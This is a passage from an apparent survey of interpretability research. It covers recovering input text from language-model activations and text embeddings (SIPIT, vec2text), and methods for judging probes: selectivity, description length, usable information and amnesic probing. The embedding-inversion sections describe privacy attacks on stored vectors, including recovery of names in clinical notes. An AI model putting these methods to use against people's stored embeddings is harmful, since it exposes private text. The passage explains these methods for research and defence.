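How coarse the rounding must be to make real texts collide depends on whether the weights or the activations are rounded. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions after rounding the weights of several models to 4 bits. Von Strauss rounded the activations and found no collisions at 8 bits but a small number at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers. The difference makes sense because rounding the weights produces a slightly different network whose activations can still vary finely, while rounding the activations merges neighbouring vectors directly. Von Strauss also found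 that, in the hardest cases, the distance per differing token between two activations shrinks as texts get longer, which leaves less room for error.

### Recovering a text token by token

An injective encoder can in principle be decoded with a look-up table of all possible texts, but the table would be impossibly large. SIPIT, an algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues, avoids needing the table by using the activations at every position. Since each activation depends only on the tokens up to that point, SIPIT can recover the first token, then use it to recover the second, and so on.

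Suppose the tiny network has w = 0.4 and someone observes the results 1 and 2.4. SIPIT tries each letter in turn and compares the network's result with the observed one:

| Position | Observed | If a | If b | If c | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | a |
| 2, after "a" | 2.4 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 3.4 | b |

This takes at most three trials per position. A text of T tokens from a vocabulary of V takes at most T × V trials, although there are V^T possible texts. For 20 tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257, that is about a million trials, compared with about 10⁹⁴ possible texts. The method also tolerates noise of less than half the distance between the two closest candidates. In the table the candidates are 1 apart, so an observed value of 2.7 would still lead to "b".

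SIPIT chooses which tokens to try by treating the unknown token's embedding as a vector that it can adjust freely. It moves this vector in the direction that reduces the mismatch, then tries the real tokens nearest to it. Nikolaou and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 Small with 100 prompts of 20 tokens, of which 90 were meaningful sentences and 10 were random tokens. SIPIT recovered every token, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. Trying tokens in random order also recovered every token but took about 3,900 seconds. On 10-token prompts in Llama-3.1-8B, with weights rounded to 4 bits, SIPIT made no errors and tried only about 0.2% of the vocabulary per token, although each prompt took about nine minutes.

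Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, studied a variant that adjusts the free vector until it settles, then tests the nearest real tokens in order and keeps the first that reproduces the observed activation. On 10-token prompts in GPT-2, it recovered 66.9% of texts exactly with up to 1,000 adjustments and 2,000 candidate tokens per position, and 97.5% with 2,000 adjustments and 10,000 candidates. Słowikowski and Majewski attribute the improvement to the wider choice of candidates, but the extra adjustments alone raised the rate to about 84%.

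The variant failed mostly on common function words, whose embeddings have many close neighbours, and recovered words with more content almost perfectly. These are failures of the search, since SIPIT recovered all 100 prompts in a direct comparison. SIPIT was also at least 27 times as fast. The variant's errors are easy to detect, even for someone who doesn't know the original text, because a wrong token leaves a mismatch with the observed activations that grows at later positions. By the end of a text, the total mismatch is about ten orders of magnitude larger than for a correct recovery.

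### Recovery from the last activation alone

Both methods need the model's weights and the activations at every position. By the theorem, the last activation is enough to identify the text, but Nikolaou and colleagues left the question of how to recover it efficiently to future work. Someone who sees only the 2.4 in the table has to test whole texts, because they can't settle the first letter before trying the second. As of the end of 2026, no published method appears to recover exact text efficiently from the last activation alone.

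Even when a text can be identified in theory, finding it is harder from a model's outputs than from its activations. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) extend the theorem from activations to the probabilities that a model assigns to its possible replies. They gave a model a hidden instruction to love a certain animal, had it write sequences of numbers, and then tried to recover the instruction from those numbers. In theory, no other instruction would fit as well given unlimited data. Their search found the right animal in 18 of 20 runs, but it returned a paraphrase of the instruction because searching for the exact wording is very hard.

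### Text embeddings

Search engines and similar systems often store a single vector for a whole passage, computed by a separate model called a text embedding model. Some companies store these vectors with outside providers, assuming that nobody can read them. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) showed that this is unsafe for short passages.

The vec2text method requires only the ability to submit texts to the embedding model and see the resulting vectors, not access to the model's weights. A first network, trained on millions of texts and their vectors, produces an initial guess at the text from the target vector. The embedding model then converts this guess to a vector. A second network takes the target vector, the guess, the guess's vector and the difference between the two vectors, and produces a corrected text. The embedding and correction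 steps repeat for up to 50 rounds. An optional beam search keeps several candidate texts in each round and continues with those whose vectors are closest to the target.

| Embedding model | Average length in tokens | First guess | 50 rounds | 50 rounds with beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base | 32 | 0% | 40.6% | 92.0% |
| OpenAI's ada-002 | 32 | 0% | 14.8% | 60.9% |
| OpenAI's ada-002 | 81 | 0.6% | 3.4% | 8.0% |

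The figures are the percentages of texts recovered exactly. Beam search more than doubled them with the same vectors and trained networks, so in many of the earlier failures the vector did contain enough information to recover the text. The low rate for longer texts is harder to interpret. The reconstructions got most of the words right, and their vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.99 with the target. Embedding models learn to give similar texts similar vectors, so the vector of a text with a few wrong words is already very close to the target, and the small remaining difference gives the second network little information for correcting those words.

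Partial recovery can still be harmful. Vec2text recovered only 26% of 32-token clinical notes exactly, but it recovered 89% of the patients' full names, which were invented for the test.

*Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (Seputis, Li and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the main vec2text results and confirmed that the method does worse on longer texts. Vec2text even recovered some passwords, which have little meaning for a network to use. Adding noise or rounding each number to 8 bits made recovery much harder, and rounding left search quality intact. SIPIT, by contrast, tolerates some noise because it only has to choose between separate candidates for one token at a time.

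Newer embedding models are also vulnerable. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) trained vec2text on three models and tested it on texts of 60 to 80 characters. With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, it recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions and 24.5% of general ones, ignoring capitalization. With GTR-base, the older model from the table, the rates were 14.8% and 11.1%. These are much lower than the 92% reported in 2023, but Elaasar and Lopes used different texts, at most five rounds and no beam search, so the lower rates aren't evidence that embeddings have become safer.

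According to *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026), *Zero2Text* requires no training on the target model's vectors beforehand. A language model proposes sentences, and the attacker learns during the attack how to translate vectors from their own model into the target model's vectors.

### How much text can one vector produce?

Kuratov and colleagues searched for a vector that makes a model write a given text, rather than examining the vector that the model computes for it. They ran a separate search for each text, keeping the model's weights fixed and adjusting a single vector placed in front of the input until the model predicted each token of the text.

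Llama-3.1-8B could reproduce texts of up to 1,568 tokens from a single vector with at least 99% of tokens correct. For random sequences of words, the limit was 792 tokens, because the model can't guess random words from context. The two limits are similar when measured by the information the vector adds to what the model could already predict, at about 4,900 bits for book passages and 4,500 for random words. With 4,096 dimensions, that is a little over 1 bit per dimension, compared with about 0.2 for decodable codes that people design using random vectors.

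These figures overstate how well the text can be read back, because Kuratov and colleagues measured accuracy by giving the model the correct earlier tokens before each prediction. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) let the model continue from its own output instead. In their runs with 1,568 tokens, accuracy fell from 99.96% to an average of about 40%, because one wrong token near the start makes the tokens after it wrong too. They solved this by adding the target tokens one at a time, each only after the model could reproduce the text so far without error. With this method, the model could reproduce an average of 1,438 tokens from a single vector unaided.

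Although the text is fully decodable from such a vector, the model can't use the vector normally. When Tarasov and colleagues put the vector in front of the original text, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about how the text continues fell from 62% to 41% (guessing would give 25%). On a test where the model had to write its answers, accuracy fell almost to zero, while a random vector in the same place did little harm. Two vectors that produce the same text can be nearly perpendicular, so the distance between them indicates nothing about what they encode.

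A vector's capacity also depends on the model that decodes it. Tarasov and colleagues cut Qwen3-8B down to its first layers and briefly retrained it. Although the number of dimensions stayed the same, a vector could hold 119 tokens when the model had one layer, 625 when it had eight, and 774 when it had all 36.

### Untrained models are injective too

The injectivity theorem applies even to an untrained transformer with random weights. If any decoder is allowed, such a network would be perfectly interpretable at both the symbol and sequence levels under Ferrone and Zanzotto's 2020 definition, because SIPIT can recover every token in the right order. Yet the network has learned nothing about language, so its activations can't reflect what words mean except by chance.

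SIPIT also doesn't interpret activations. It runs the model on its guesses and checks whether the results match. The same procedure would work on a cryptographic hash, a function that turns a text into a short string of digits designed to look random. Given a hash of the first word, the first two words, and so on, a program could recover the text by trying every word in the dictionary at each step, even though the hash doesn't organise words by meaning. Consistent with this, Nikolaou and colleagues found that SIPIT recovered 100-token sequences of random tokens somewhat faster than ordinary sentences (107 seconds against 129 for Wikipedia).

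Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that if a probe fails to find some property of the text in an activation, the cause can't be missing information. This is correct within the limits of the theorem, but it applies equally to every property of the text and to every layer, trained or untrained. It therefore can't explain why a probe succeeds on one layer and fails on another. The layers differ in usable information, which depends on how powerful the decoder is allowed to be.

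## What does it show when a probe can predict a property from a vector?

A probe is a small model that a researcher trains to predict a known property of a text from a vector. If a vector determines the whole text, it contains every property of the text in some form. A probe's success is therefore informative only if it shows that the property is easy to extract or that the language model uses it.

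### A probing experiment from data to score

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, ran a typical experiment on parts of speech:

1. Take texts in which linguists have tagged every word. The Penn Treebank, a collection of news articles, has about 40,000 training sentences and 45 tags, such as "singular noun" and "past-tense verb".
2. Run the sentences through a trained language model and record the vector at each word. The model here was ELMo, from 2018, whose layers have 1,024 dimensions. Its weights stay fixed.
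3. Train a probe to predict the tag from the vector alone. A linear probe computes softmax(Ah + b), where h is the vector, A is a matrix with one row per tag, and b is a list of constants. The softmax function turns the 45 scores into probabilities.
4. Test the probe on new sentences and report the percentage of correct tags.

On ELMo's first layer, the linear probe got 97.2% of tags right, but most English words nearly always have the same tag wherever they appear. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, got 93.7% with a larger probe on ELMo's lowest layer, which represents each word without its neighbours. Only the last few percentage points depend on context, which is needed to tell, for example, whether "walk" is a noun or a verb.

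### Recovering syntax trees

In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) looked for a whole dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. In "a cat swallows a mouse", "cat" and "mouse" are each linked to "swallows", and each "a" is linked to its noun. The tree distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them, so it is 1 between "cat" and "swallows", and 4 between the two "a"s.

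The structural probe is a matrix B that defines a squared distance between the vectors of two words:

d_B(h_i, h_j)² = (B(h_i − h_j))ᵀ (B(h_i − h_j)).

Training adjusts B to make this number as close as possible to the tree distance for every pair of words in each training sentence. A program then recovers a tree by finding the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance.

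Hewitt and Manning used squared distances because they worked better in practice, and there is a geometric reason to expect this. For example, "swallows" could be at (0, 0, 0, 0), "cat" at (1, 0, 0, 0) and its article at (1, 1, 0, 0), "mouse" at (0, 0, 1, 0) and its article at (0, 0, 1, 1). Each link is then a step of length 1 in its own dimension, so the squared distance between any two words equals the number of links between them. The two articles are four links apart, and they differ by 1 in all four dimensions, so their squared distance is 4. Ordinary distances can't match the number of links in every tree. If a verb has three dependents, each would have to be 1 unit from the verb and 2 units from the other dependents. Any two of them would then be on exactly opposite sides of the verb, which is impossible for three points.

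The score is the percentage of correct links, ignoring their direction.

| Vectors | Correct links |
|---|---|
| None (link each word to the next) | 48.9% |
| ELMo's word vectors, without context | 26.8% |
| The same word vectors, mixed by an untrained network | 59.8% |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% |

A similar probe used the squared length of Bh to predict a word's depth in the tree. With BERT-large, it found the root of the sentence 89.4% of the time. The matrix B needs only 64 to 128 rows, so the syntax the probe finds occupies a small part of the space.

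Later work weakened the claim that these models store syntax as squared distance. In *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020), a parser as small as the probe found 11.1 percentage points more of the syntactic links in English than the probe did. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* tested probes on grammatical but meaningless sentences, and one probe's score fell by 15.4 points on average. The probes had evidently relied partly on which words tend to go together in meaning.

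### Recovering the structure of program code

A program's syntax tree also has labelled inner nodes, such as "assignment", which distances between words don't supply. Hernández López, Weyssow and colleagues (2022), in *AST-Probe*, solved this by turning each tree into three lists. Their example includes the Python statements "selected = element" and "break", which have four tokens and three gaps between them. They first convert the tree so that every inner node has two branches. For each gap, they record the height of the lowest node that covers the tokens on both sides, which gives (2, 1, 3).

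To rebuild the tree, a program splits the tokens at the highest number, which separates "break" from the rest. It then splits at the 2, which separates "selected" from "= element", and finally at the 1. Only the ranking of the numbers matters, so (20, 5, 30) would give the same tree. The other two lists contain the labels of the inner nodes and any labels that belong to single tokens.

The probe projects the vectors onto a smaller space. It predicts the first list from the squared distance between neighbouring tokens in that space, and the other two from similarity to learned label vectors. The F1 score combines the share of predicted nodes that are correct with the share of true nodes that the probe finds.

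| Model | Python | JavaScript | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT with untrained layers | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| RoBERTa, trained on English text | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| GraphCodeBERT, trained on code | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.82 |

The middle layers did best, and 64 to 128 of the 768 dimensions were again enough. Hernández López and colleagues conclude that the models encode the grammar of programming languages. But RoBERTa, which was trained on English, had a lead over the untrained layers more than 80% as large as GraphCodeBERT's. Skills learned from English, such as keeping track of nested phrases, may carry over to code, or the probe itself may have learned much of the grammar from its 20,000 training examples.

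### Control tasks and selectivity

The same doubt applies to every probe, because a probe learns from labelled examples. In the extreme case, a very large probe could reconstruct the sentence from the vector and then parse it. It would be very accurate on any vector that preserves the text, however badly the information in that vector is organised.

Hewitt and Liang proposed a control task to detect this. They gave every distinct word a random tag, so that "cat" might always be number 17 and "walk" always number 3. Because the tags are random, a probe can only learn them by memorising which word has which tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

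| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units has over a million weights, compared with about 46,000 for the linear probe. It scores only 0.1 points higher on the real tags, and most of its extra capacity goes into memorising.

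Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe scored 97.2% on ELMo's first layer, 96.6% on its second and 96.3% on an untrained network, so by accuracy the second layer looks hardly better than the untrained network. But selectivity was 31.4 on the second layer, 26.0 on the first and 20.6 on the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer benefit because they can more easily tell which word a vector represents.

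For dependency links, the large probe did slightly better on the control task (93.0%) than on real links (92.3%). But that control is rather easy, since each word always links to itself, the first word or the last word. The low selectivity here may therefore reflect the control as much as the probe.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that the ideal solution to a control task is a look-up table, so probes that are bad at memorising score better on selectivity. But knowing a language includes having memorised its words. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that works by prompting the language model got 74.48% of random tags right. This made it look like the least selective probe, but another test in the same paper suggested the opposite. The tests may disagree because random tags depend on the identity of the word,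 which the vectors encode. A score on random tags therefore depends on the vectors as well as the probe.

### Description length

Voita and Titov measure how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. Suppose Alice has the vectors and the tags, Bob has only the vectors, and Alice wants to send him the tags in as few bits as possible. With 45 possible tags and no probe, each tag takes log₂ 45, or about 5.5 bits. If both have a probe that gives the right tag a probability of 0.9, the tag takes only −log₂ 0.9, or about 0.15 bits. But Bob doesn't have the probe at first, so the message also has to include the bits needed to get it to him.

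In the online code, Alice sends the first 0.1% of the tags without a probe. She and Bob then train identical probes on those tags, use them to encode the next batch, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until they reach the end. The total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ p_θᵢ(batch i + 1),

where t₁ is the number of tags in the first batch, K is the number of possible tags, and p_θᵢ is the probability that the probe trained on the first i batches gives to all the correct tags in the next one. The code is short if the probe learns well from few examples.

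The variational code instead pays for the probe's weights directly:

L = KL(β‖α) − E_{θ∼β} Σⱼ log₂ p_θ(yⱼ | xⱼ).

Here α is a distribution over weights that Alice and Bob agree on in advance, and β is the distribution after training. The first term measures how far training moved the weights, and the second is the length of the code for the tags yⱼ given the vectors xⱼ.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Variational code, real tags | Variational code, random tags |
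|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no context) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 kilobits | 267 kilobits |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 kilobits | 470 kilobits |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103 kilobits | 612 kilobits |

On layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the code for the random tags was 64% longer. The variational method also removes units that a probe doesn't need. On layer 0, it left the probe's two hidden layers with 33 and 49 units for the real tags, and 214 and 137 for the random ones.

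Description length was also more stable than accuracy. Changing the probe's random seed could change which of layers 1 and 2 ranked higher by accuracy, but not which ranked higher by description length.

### Untrained networks

Another control keeps the real task but removes the model's training. Voita and Titov randomized the weights in all of ELMo's layers above the word vectors and probed the trained and randomized versions, this time on a different corpus.

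| Vectors | Part of speech | Code length | Semantic roles | Code length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors only | 91.3% | 483 kilobits | 81.1% | 411 kilobits |
| Layer 1, random weights | 95.7% | 273 kilobits | 84.4% | 306 kilobits |
| Layer 1, trained | 97.8% | 209 kilobits | 91.9% | 228 kilobits |

For parts of speech, random layers provide about two thirds of the gain in accuracy that trained layers provide over the word vectors. Random layers mix in the vectors of neighbouring words, and the probe learns to use the mixture. For semantic roles, which describe who did what to whom, random layers provide less than a third of the gain. Researchers can therefore infer little from a probe's result about what a model has learned unless they also run the same probe on an untrained version of the model.

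Code length does not settle every comparison either. In deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the variational code was slightly longer for the trained second layer than for the random one (56.8 against 54.3 kilobits), but the online code was shorter (55 against 65). Voita and Titov say that the two codes agree, which is true of most of their results but not this one.

### Why total information cannot rank vectors

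Pimentel and colleagues argue that worrying about large probes is a mistake. They define the aim of probing as measuring mutual information. If T is a tag and R is a vector, this is

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R),

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag in bits and H(T | R) is what remains once the vector is known. A probe's average loss can't be lower than H(T | R), so every probe gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and the most accurate probe gives the best one. From this point of view, there is no difference between a probe that learns the task and a vector that encodes the property.

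But this definition has an awkward consequence. Let S be the sentence and R now all its vectors. Computation can't add information about the tags, so R can't contain more than S. If different sentences always have different vectors, S can be computed from R, so R can't contain less either:

I(T; S) ≥ I(T; R) ≥ I(T; S).

All three quantities are therefore equal. Pimentel and colleagues assumed that BERT's vectors are unique, and the injectivity theorem, proved later, gives a similar result for decoder-only transformers. If the vectors are unique, total information about syntax is the same in every layer of every model, trained or not, so it can't show which vectors represent syntax better. Pimentel and colleagues say that a perfect probe would teach us only about the language.

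They still ran the experiment in eleven languages, comparing multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word a single vector regardless of context. In English, the uncertainty about a part-of-speech tag was 3.61 bits. It fell to 0.39 bits with fastText and 0.23 bits with BERT, a difference of 0.16 bits. For dependency labels, BERT's advantage was at most 12% of the total uncertainty.

In six languages, fastText did slightly better than BERT on parts of speech. But BERT's vector must contain at least as much information about them, because it determines the word and therefore the word's fastText vector. The probes must have missed some of that information, even though Pimentel and colleagues had trained 50 for each estimate and kept the best. So even this experiment measured what probes could extract, rather than total information. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers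 needed a rigorous definition of "ease of extraction".

### Usable information

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) starts with the example of an encrypted message about an enemy's plans. In Shannon's theory, the encrypted message contains as much information about those plans as the original, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but anyone with limited computing power can get almost no information from it.

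Their solution is to choose a class V of decoders in advance. The remaining uncertainty about a property Y, given a vector X, is the lowest average loss that any decoder in the class can achieve:

H_V(Y | X) = inf_{f ∈ V} E[−log₂ f[x](y)],

where f[x](y) is the probability that decoder f gives to the right answer y after seeing x. Usable information is the reduction in uncertainty compared with decoders that see no vector:

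I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information.

How much information a probe can use depends on the class of decoders it comes from. Suppose that the words "dog", "dogs", "rock" and "rocks" are equally frequent and have the coordinates "animate" and "plural". The probe has to predict either "animate" or the odd feature that is 1 for "dog" and "rocks" and 0 for the other two. Each property has 1 bit of uncertainty. The table shows how many bits each class of decoders can use, before and after the 45-degree rotation.

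| Property | Vectors | Any function | Linear probe | Any function of one dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animate | Original | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animate | Rotated | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Odd feature | Original | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Odd feature | Rotated | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A linear probe for the odd feature can't do better than giving every word a probability of ½, with or without the rotation. Its scores for "dog" and "rocks" always have the same sum as its scores for "dogs" and "rock", so raising one sum raises the other.

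The rotation affects a decoder that reads only one dimension. The first rotated coordinate is 0.71 for both "dog" and "rocks", so a decoder that reads it can predict the odd feature perfectly but can't predict "animate" for those two words. Of the classes of decoder, this one is closest to a person who reads a vector one dimension at a time. Human-interpretability and decodability can then both be described as usable information, but for different decoders.

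Computation can also create usable information, although it can't increase the total. If a layer calculates the odd feature and adds it to the vector as a third dimension, the information a linear probe can use rises from 0 bits to 1. This is why a probe can do better on a later layer than on an earlier one, or on a trained network than on an untrained one, even if all of them preserve the whole text. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses the same definition to compare the representations of different models, and *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that this definition puts such comparisons on a common scale of bits.

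The definition leaves the choice of V to the researcher, and different choices can reverse a ranking, as in the last column of the table. It is also based only on the best decoder in the class, while description length also accounts for how many examples it takes to find that decoder. The explicitness score in *DCI-ES* tests a range of probe sizes instead of one, but it still depends on the type of probe.

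### Properties that the task does not need

Even if a property is easy to extract, the model may not use it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this with natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained networks on about 70,000 sentence pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the task. They trained other networks on the same number of ordinary pairs, then probed both groups for tense.

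The probe was right 82.8% of the time on one kind of network trained only on the past tense and 82.9% of the time on its ordinary counterpart. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Results were similar for the number (singular or plural) of the subject and object.

Most of this information came from the GloVe word vectors the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, accuracy on tense fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, which was still above chance and about the same for both networks.

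Another experiment used an invented task in which a network had to compare the first letters of two strings of a's and b's. A c was inserted at a random later position in half of the strings. The c was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could detect it from the network's vectors with accuracy far above chance. Networks with fewer dimensions encoded it less well, perhaps because they had less room for irrelevant details.

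These networks were much simpler than today's language models, but the experiments were enough to show that a property can be encoded without being useful. A language model has a much broader task, for which tense is certainly useful, so the question there is whether a given layer still uses it.

### Removing the property

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tried to find out whether BERT uses a property by removing it from BERT's vectors and checking whether BERT got worse at predicting words. They trained a linear probe for the property, projected the vectors so that their components along the directions the probe used became zero, and trained a new probe on the result. They repeated this until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common answer. For example, removing "animate" from the original vectors for "dog" and "rock" sets the first coordinate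 to 0, which makes the two vectors identical.

Any damage to the vectors could make predictions worse, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. Before any removal, BERT predicted 94% of words correctly. (It could see the word it had to predict, which makes the task easy.)

| Property | Probe accuracy before removal | Words predicted after removal | After removing random directions |
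|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe could find the starts and ends of phrases fairly well, but removing this information from the vectors did not hurt BERT's word predictions when the word was visible. Across the six properties, a probe's accuracy had practically no correlation with how much removing the property hurt prediction. When the word to be predicted was hidden, removing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by about a point, so BERT may use them a little in that setting.

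The large effects in the table are less reliable than they look. To erase grammatical relations, the method removed 738 directions from BERT's vectors, which have only 768 dimensions. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the experiments. In two of them, removing random directions did more damage than removing the property. The paper then tests two methods that are more precise and need to remove only 12 to 45 directions. For each possible label, mean projection removes the direction from the average vector of the other labels to the average vector of that label. LEACE provably removes everything a linear probe could use.

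| Property | Repeated probes: property / random | Mean projection: property / random | LEACE: property / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7% / 4.7% | 79.5% / 94.0% | 86.8% / 93.7% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 14.6% / 4.9% | 65.4% / 93.9% | 71.0% / 94.0% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 73.0% / 90.2% | 86.9% / 94.1% | 90.2% / 94.0% |

BERT seems to use all three properties, but much less than the 2020 results suggested. Removing grammatical relations lowers accuracy by 7 to 15 points, not 87. Removing the 12-tag version mostly affected small words such as determiners and conjunctions. Removal also blocks only linear decoders, so even if removing a property does no harm, later layers might still have access to it in a more complicated form.

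### Probes on large language models

Researchers now use structural probes and control tasks on much larger models, with some changes. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) points out that distances between words show neither the direction nor the type of a grammatical link, and introduces a "polar probe" to recover both. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) examines the polar probe alongside the original structural probe. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) keeps the structural probe but scores each of 42 grammatical relations separately, since an average can hide relations that the probe misses. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) trains the probe on ordinary dependency trees and then uses its distances to test a different theory of grammar.

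Selectivity also remains a standard check. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) uses random tags to judge part-of-speech probes, much as Hewitt and Liang did. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, high selectivity indicates that a representation "genuinely encodes" the property. This claim is too strong if "genuinely encodes" means the model learned the property, because Hewitt and Liang's linear probe had a selectivity of 20.6 even on an untrained network.

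*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a more careful control in its study of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Its probes take activations from a chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and predict whether patching an activation into another run of the model will recover the right answer. Activations from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising the position. The control therefore shuffles the success labels among activations from the same position, which keeps the link between position and success but removes any other link between activations and labels. All 50 probes scored higher than their controls, by an average of 0.28 for Llama and 0.26 for Qwen, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

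This design also gives some evidence about what the model uses, not just what the vector encodes, because the label records what happened when the model ran with the activation in place. But a probe could still rely on something that correlates with success without causing it. To test whether the probe's direction causes success, researchers have to change the activation along that direction and run the model again.

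## What does a low reconstruction error show?

A probe tests for one property and doesn't show what else a vector contains. Another approach is to write a symbolic description of the whole vector, rebuild the vector from that description, and measure the distance between the rebuilt vector and the original. This distance is also a reconstruction error, but it measures something different from the error Ferrone and Zanzotto defined.

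*Recursive Tree Grammar Autoencoders* (Paaßen, Koprinska and Yacef, 2020) describes an encoder that turns the symbolic tree for a formula such as "x and not y" into a vector, and a decoder that turns the vector back into a tree. The reconstruction error is the dissimilarity between the two trees. A low error shows that the vector preserves the formula, although it is also partly due to the decoder's grammar, which rules out invalid trees such as an "and" with three branches.

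The other round trip converts a vector into a symbolic description and then back into a vector. Here a high error means that the description misses something in the vector or that the method of rebuilding is poor. Neither a high nor a low error shows whether any symbols were lost.

### Squared error and variance explained

The squared error between a vector x and its copy x̂, ‖x − x̂‖², is hard to interpret alone, because doubling every coordinate quadruples it. Researchers therefore often report the fraction of variance explained, also written R²:

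FVE = 1 − Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²,

where x̄ is the average vector and the sums run over all the vectors. It is 1 for perfect copies and 0 if every copy is the average vector.

Suppose a network represents 100 sentences in two dimensions. The first coordinate is 2 for the 50 sentences about animals and −2 for the 50 about rocks. The second coordinate is 1 for the 10 sentences that contain "not" (five on each topic) and 0 for the rest. The average vector is (0, 0.1).

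| What the description gives | Copy of (2, 1) | Total squared error | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (0, 0.1) | 409 | 0 |
| Topic | (2, 0.1) | 9 | 0.978 |
| Whether there is a "not" | (0, 1) | 400 | 0.022 |
| Both | (2, 1) | 0 | 1 |

A description that gives only the topic explains 98% of the variance, but it produces the same reconstruction for "the cat ate the mouse" and "the cat did not eat the mouse". If the network has to judge whether sentences are true, the description that explains 2% may be more useful. Variance reflects how far apart the vectors are, but a later layer can multiply a small difference by 100.

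Breaking the error down by group would reveal the problem, since the average squared error is 0.81 for sentences with "not" and 0.01 for the others. But this works only if someone thinks to check that group. A more general test is to feed the copies back into the network and see whether its output changes.

### Tensor product decomposition networks

McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018), in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, used this feed-back test on recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time. An encoder network compressed up to six digits into a single vector, and a decoder network produced an output from it. The researchers suspected that the vectors were sums of tensor products, with each digit bound to a role as in Smolensky's scheme, although nobody had designed them that way. They tested this in three steps:

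1. Choose a set of roles, such as positions counted from the left. The description of 5, 2, 4 is then "5 first, 2 second, 4 third". It comes from the input, not from the vector.
2. Train a tensor product decomposition network to turn the descriptions into copies of the encoder's vectors. It learns a vector for each digit, a vector for each role, and a matrix that maps the sum of their tensor products to the encoder's space.
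3. Give the copies to the original decoder, without retraining it, and count how often its output is correct. This share is the substitution accuracy.

| Task | From left | From right | From both ends | Neighbouring digits | Place in a tree | No roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the digits | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Reverse them | 0.06 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
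| Sort them | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Alternate between the left and right ends | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.00 |

A description with no roles lists the digits but not their order. That is enough for sorting, where the original order doesn't matter, but not for copying. The networks evidently kept the order only if the task required it.

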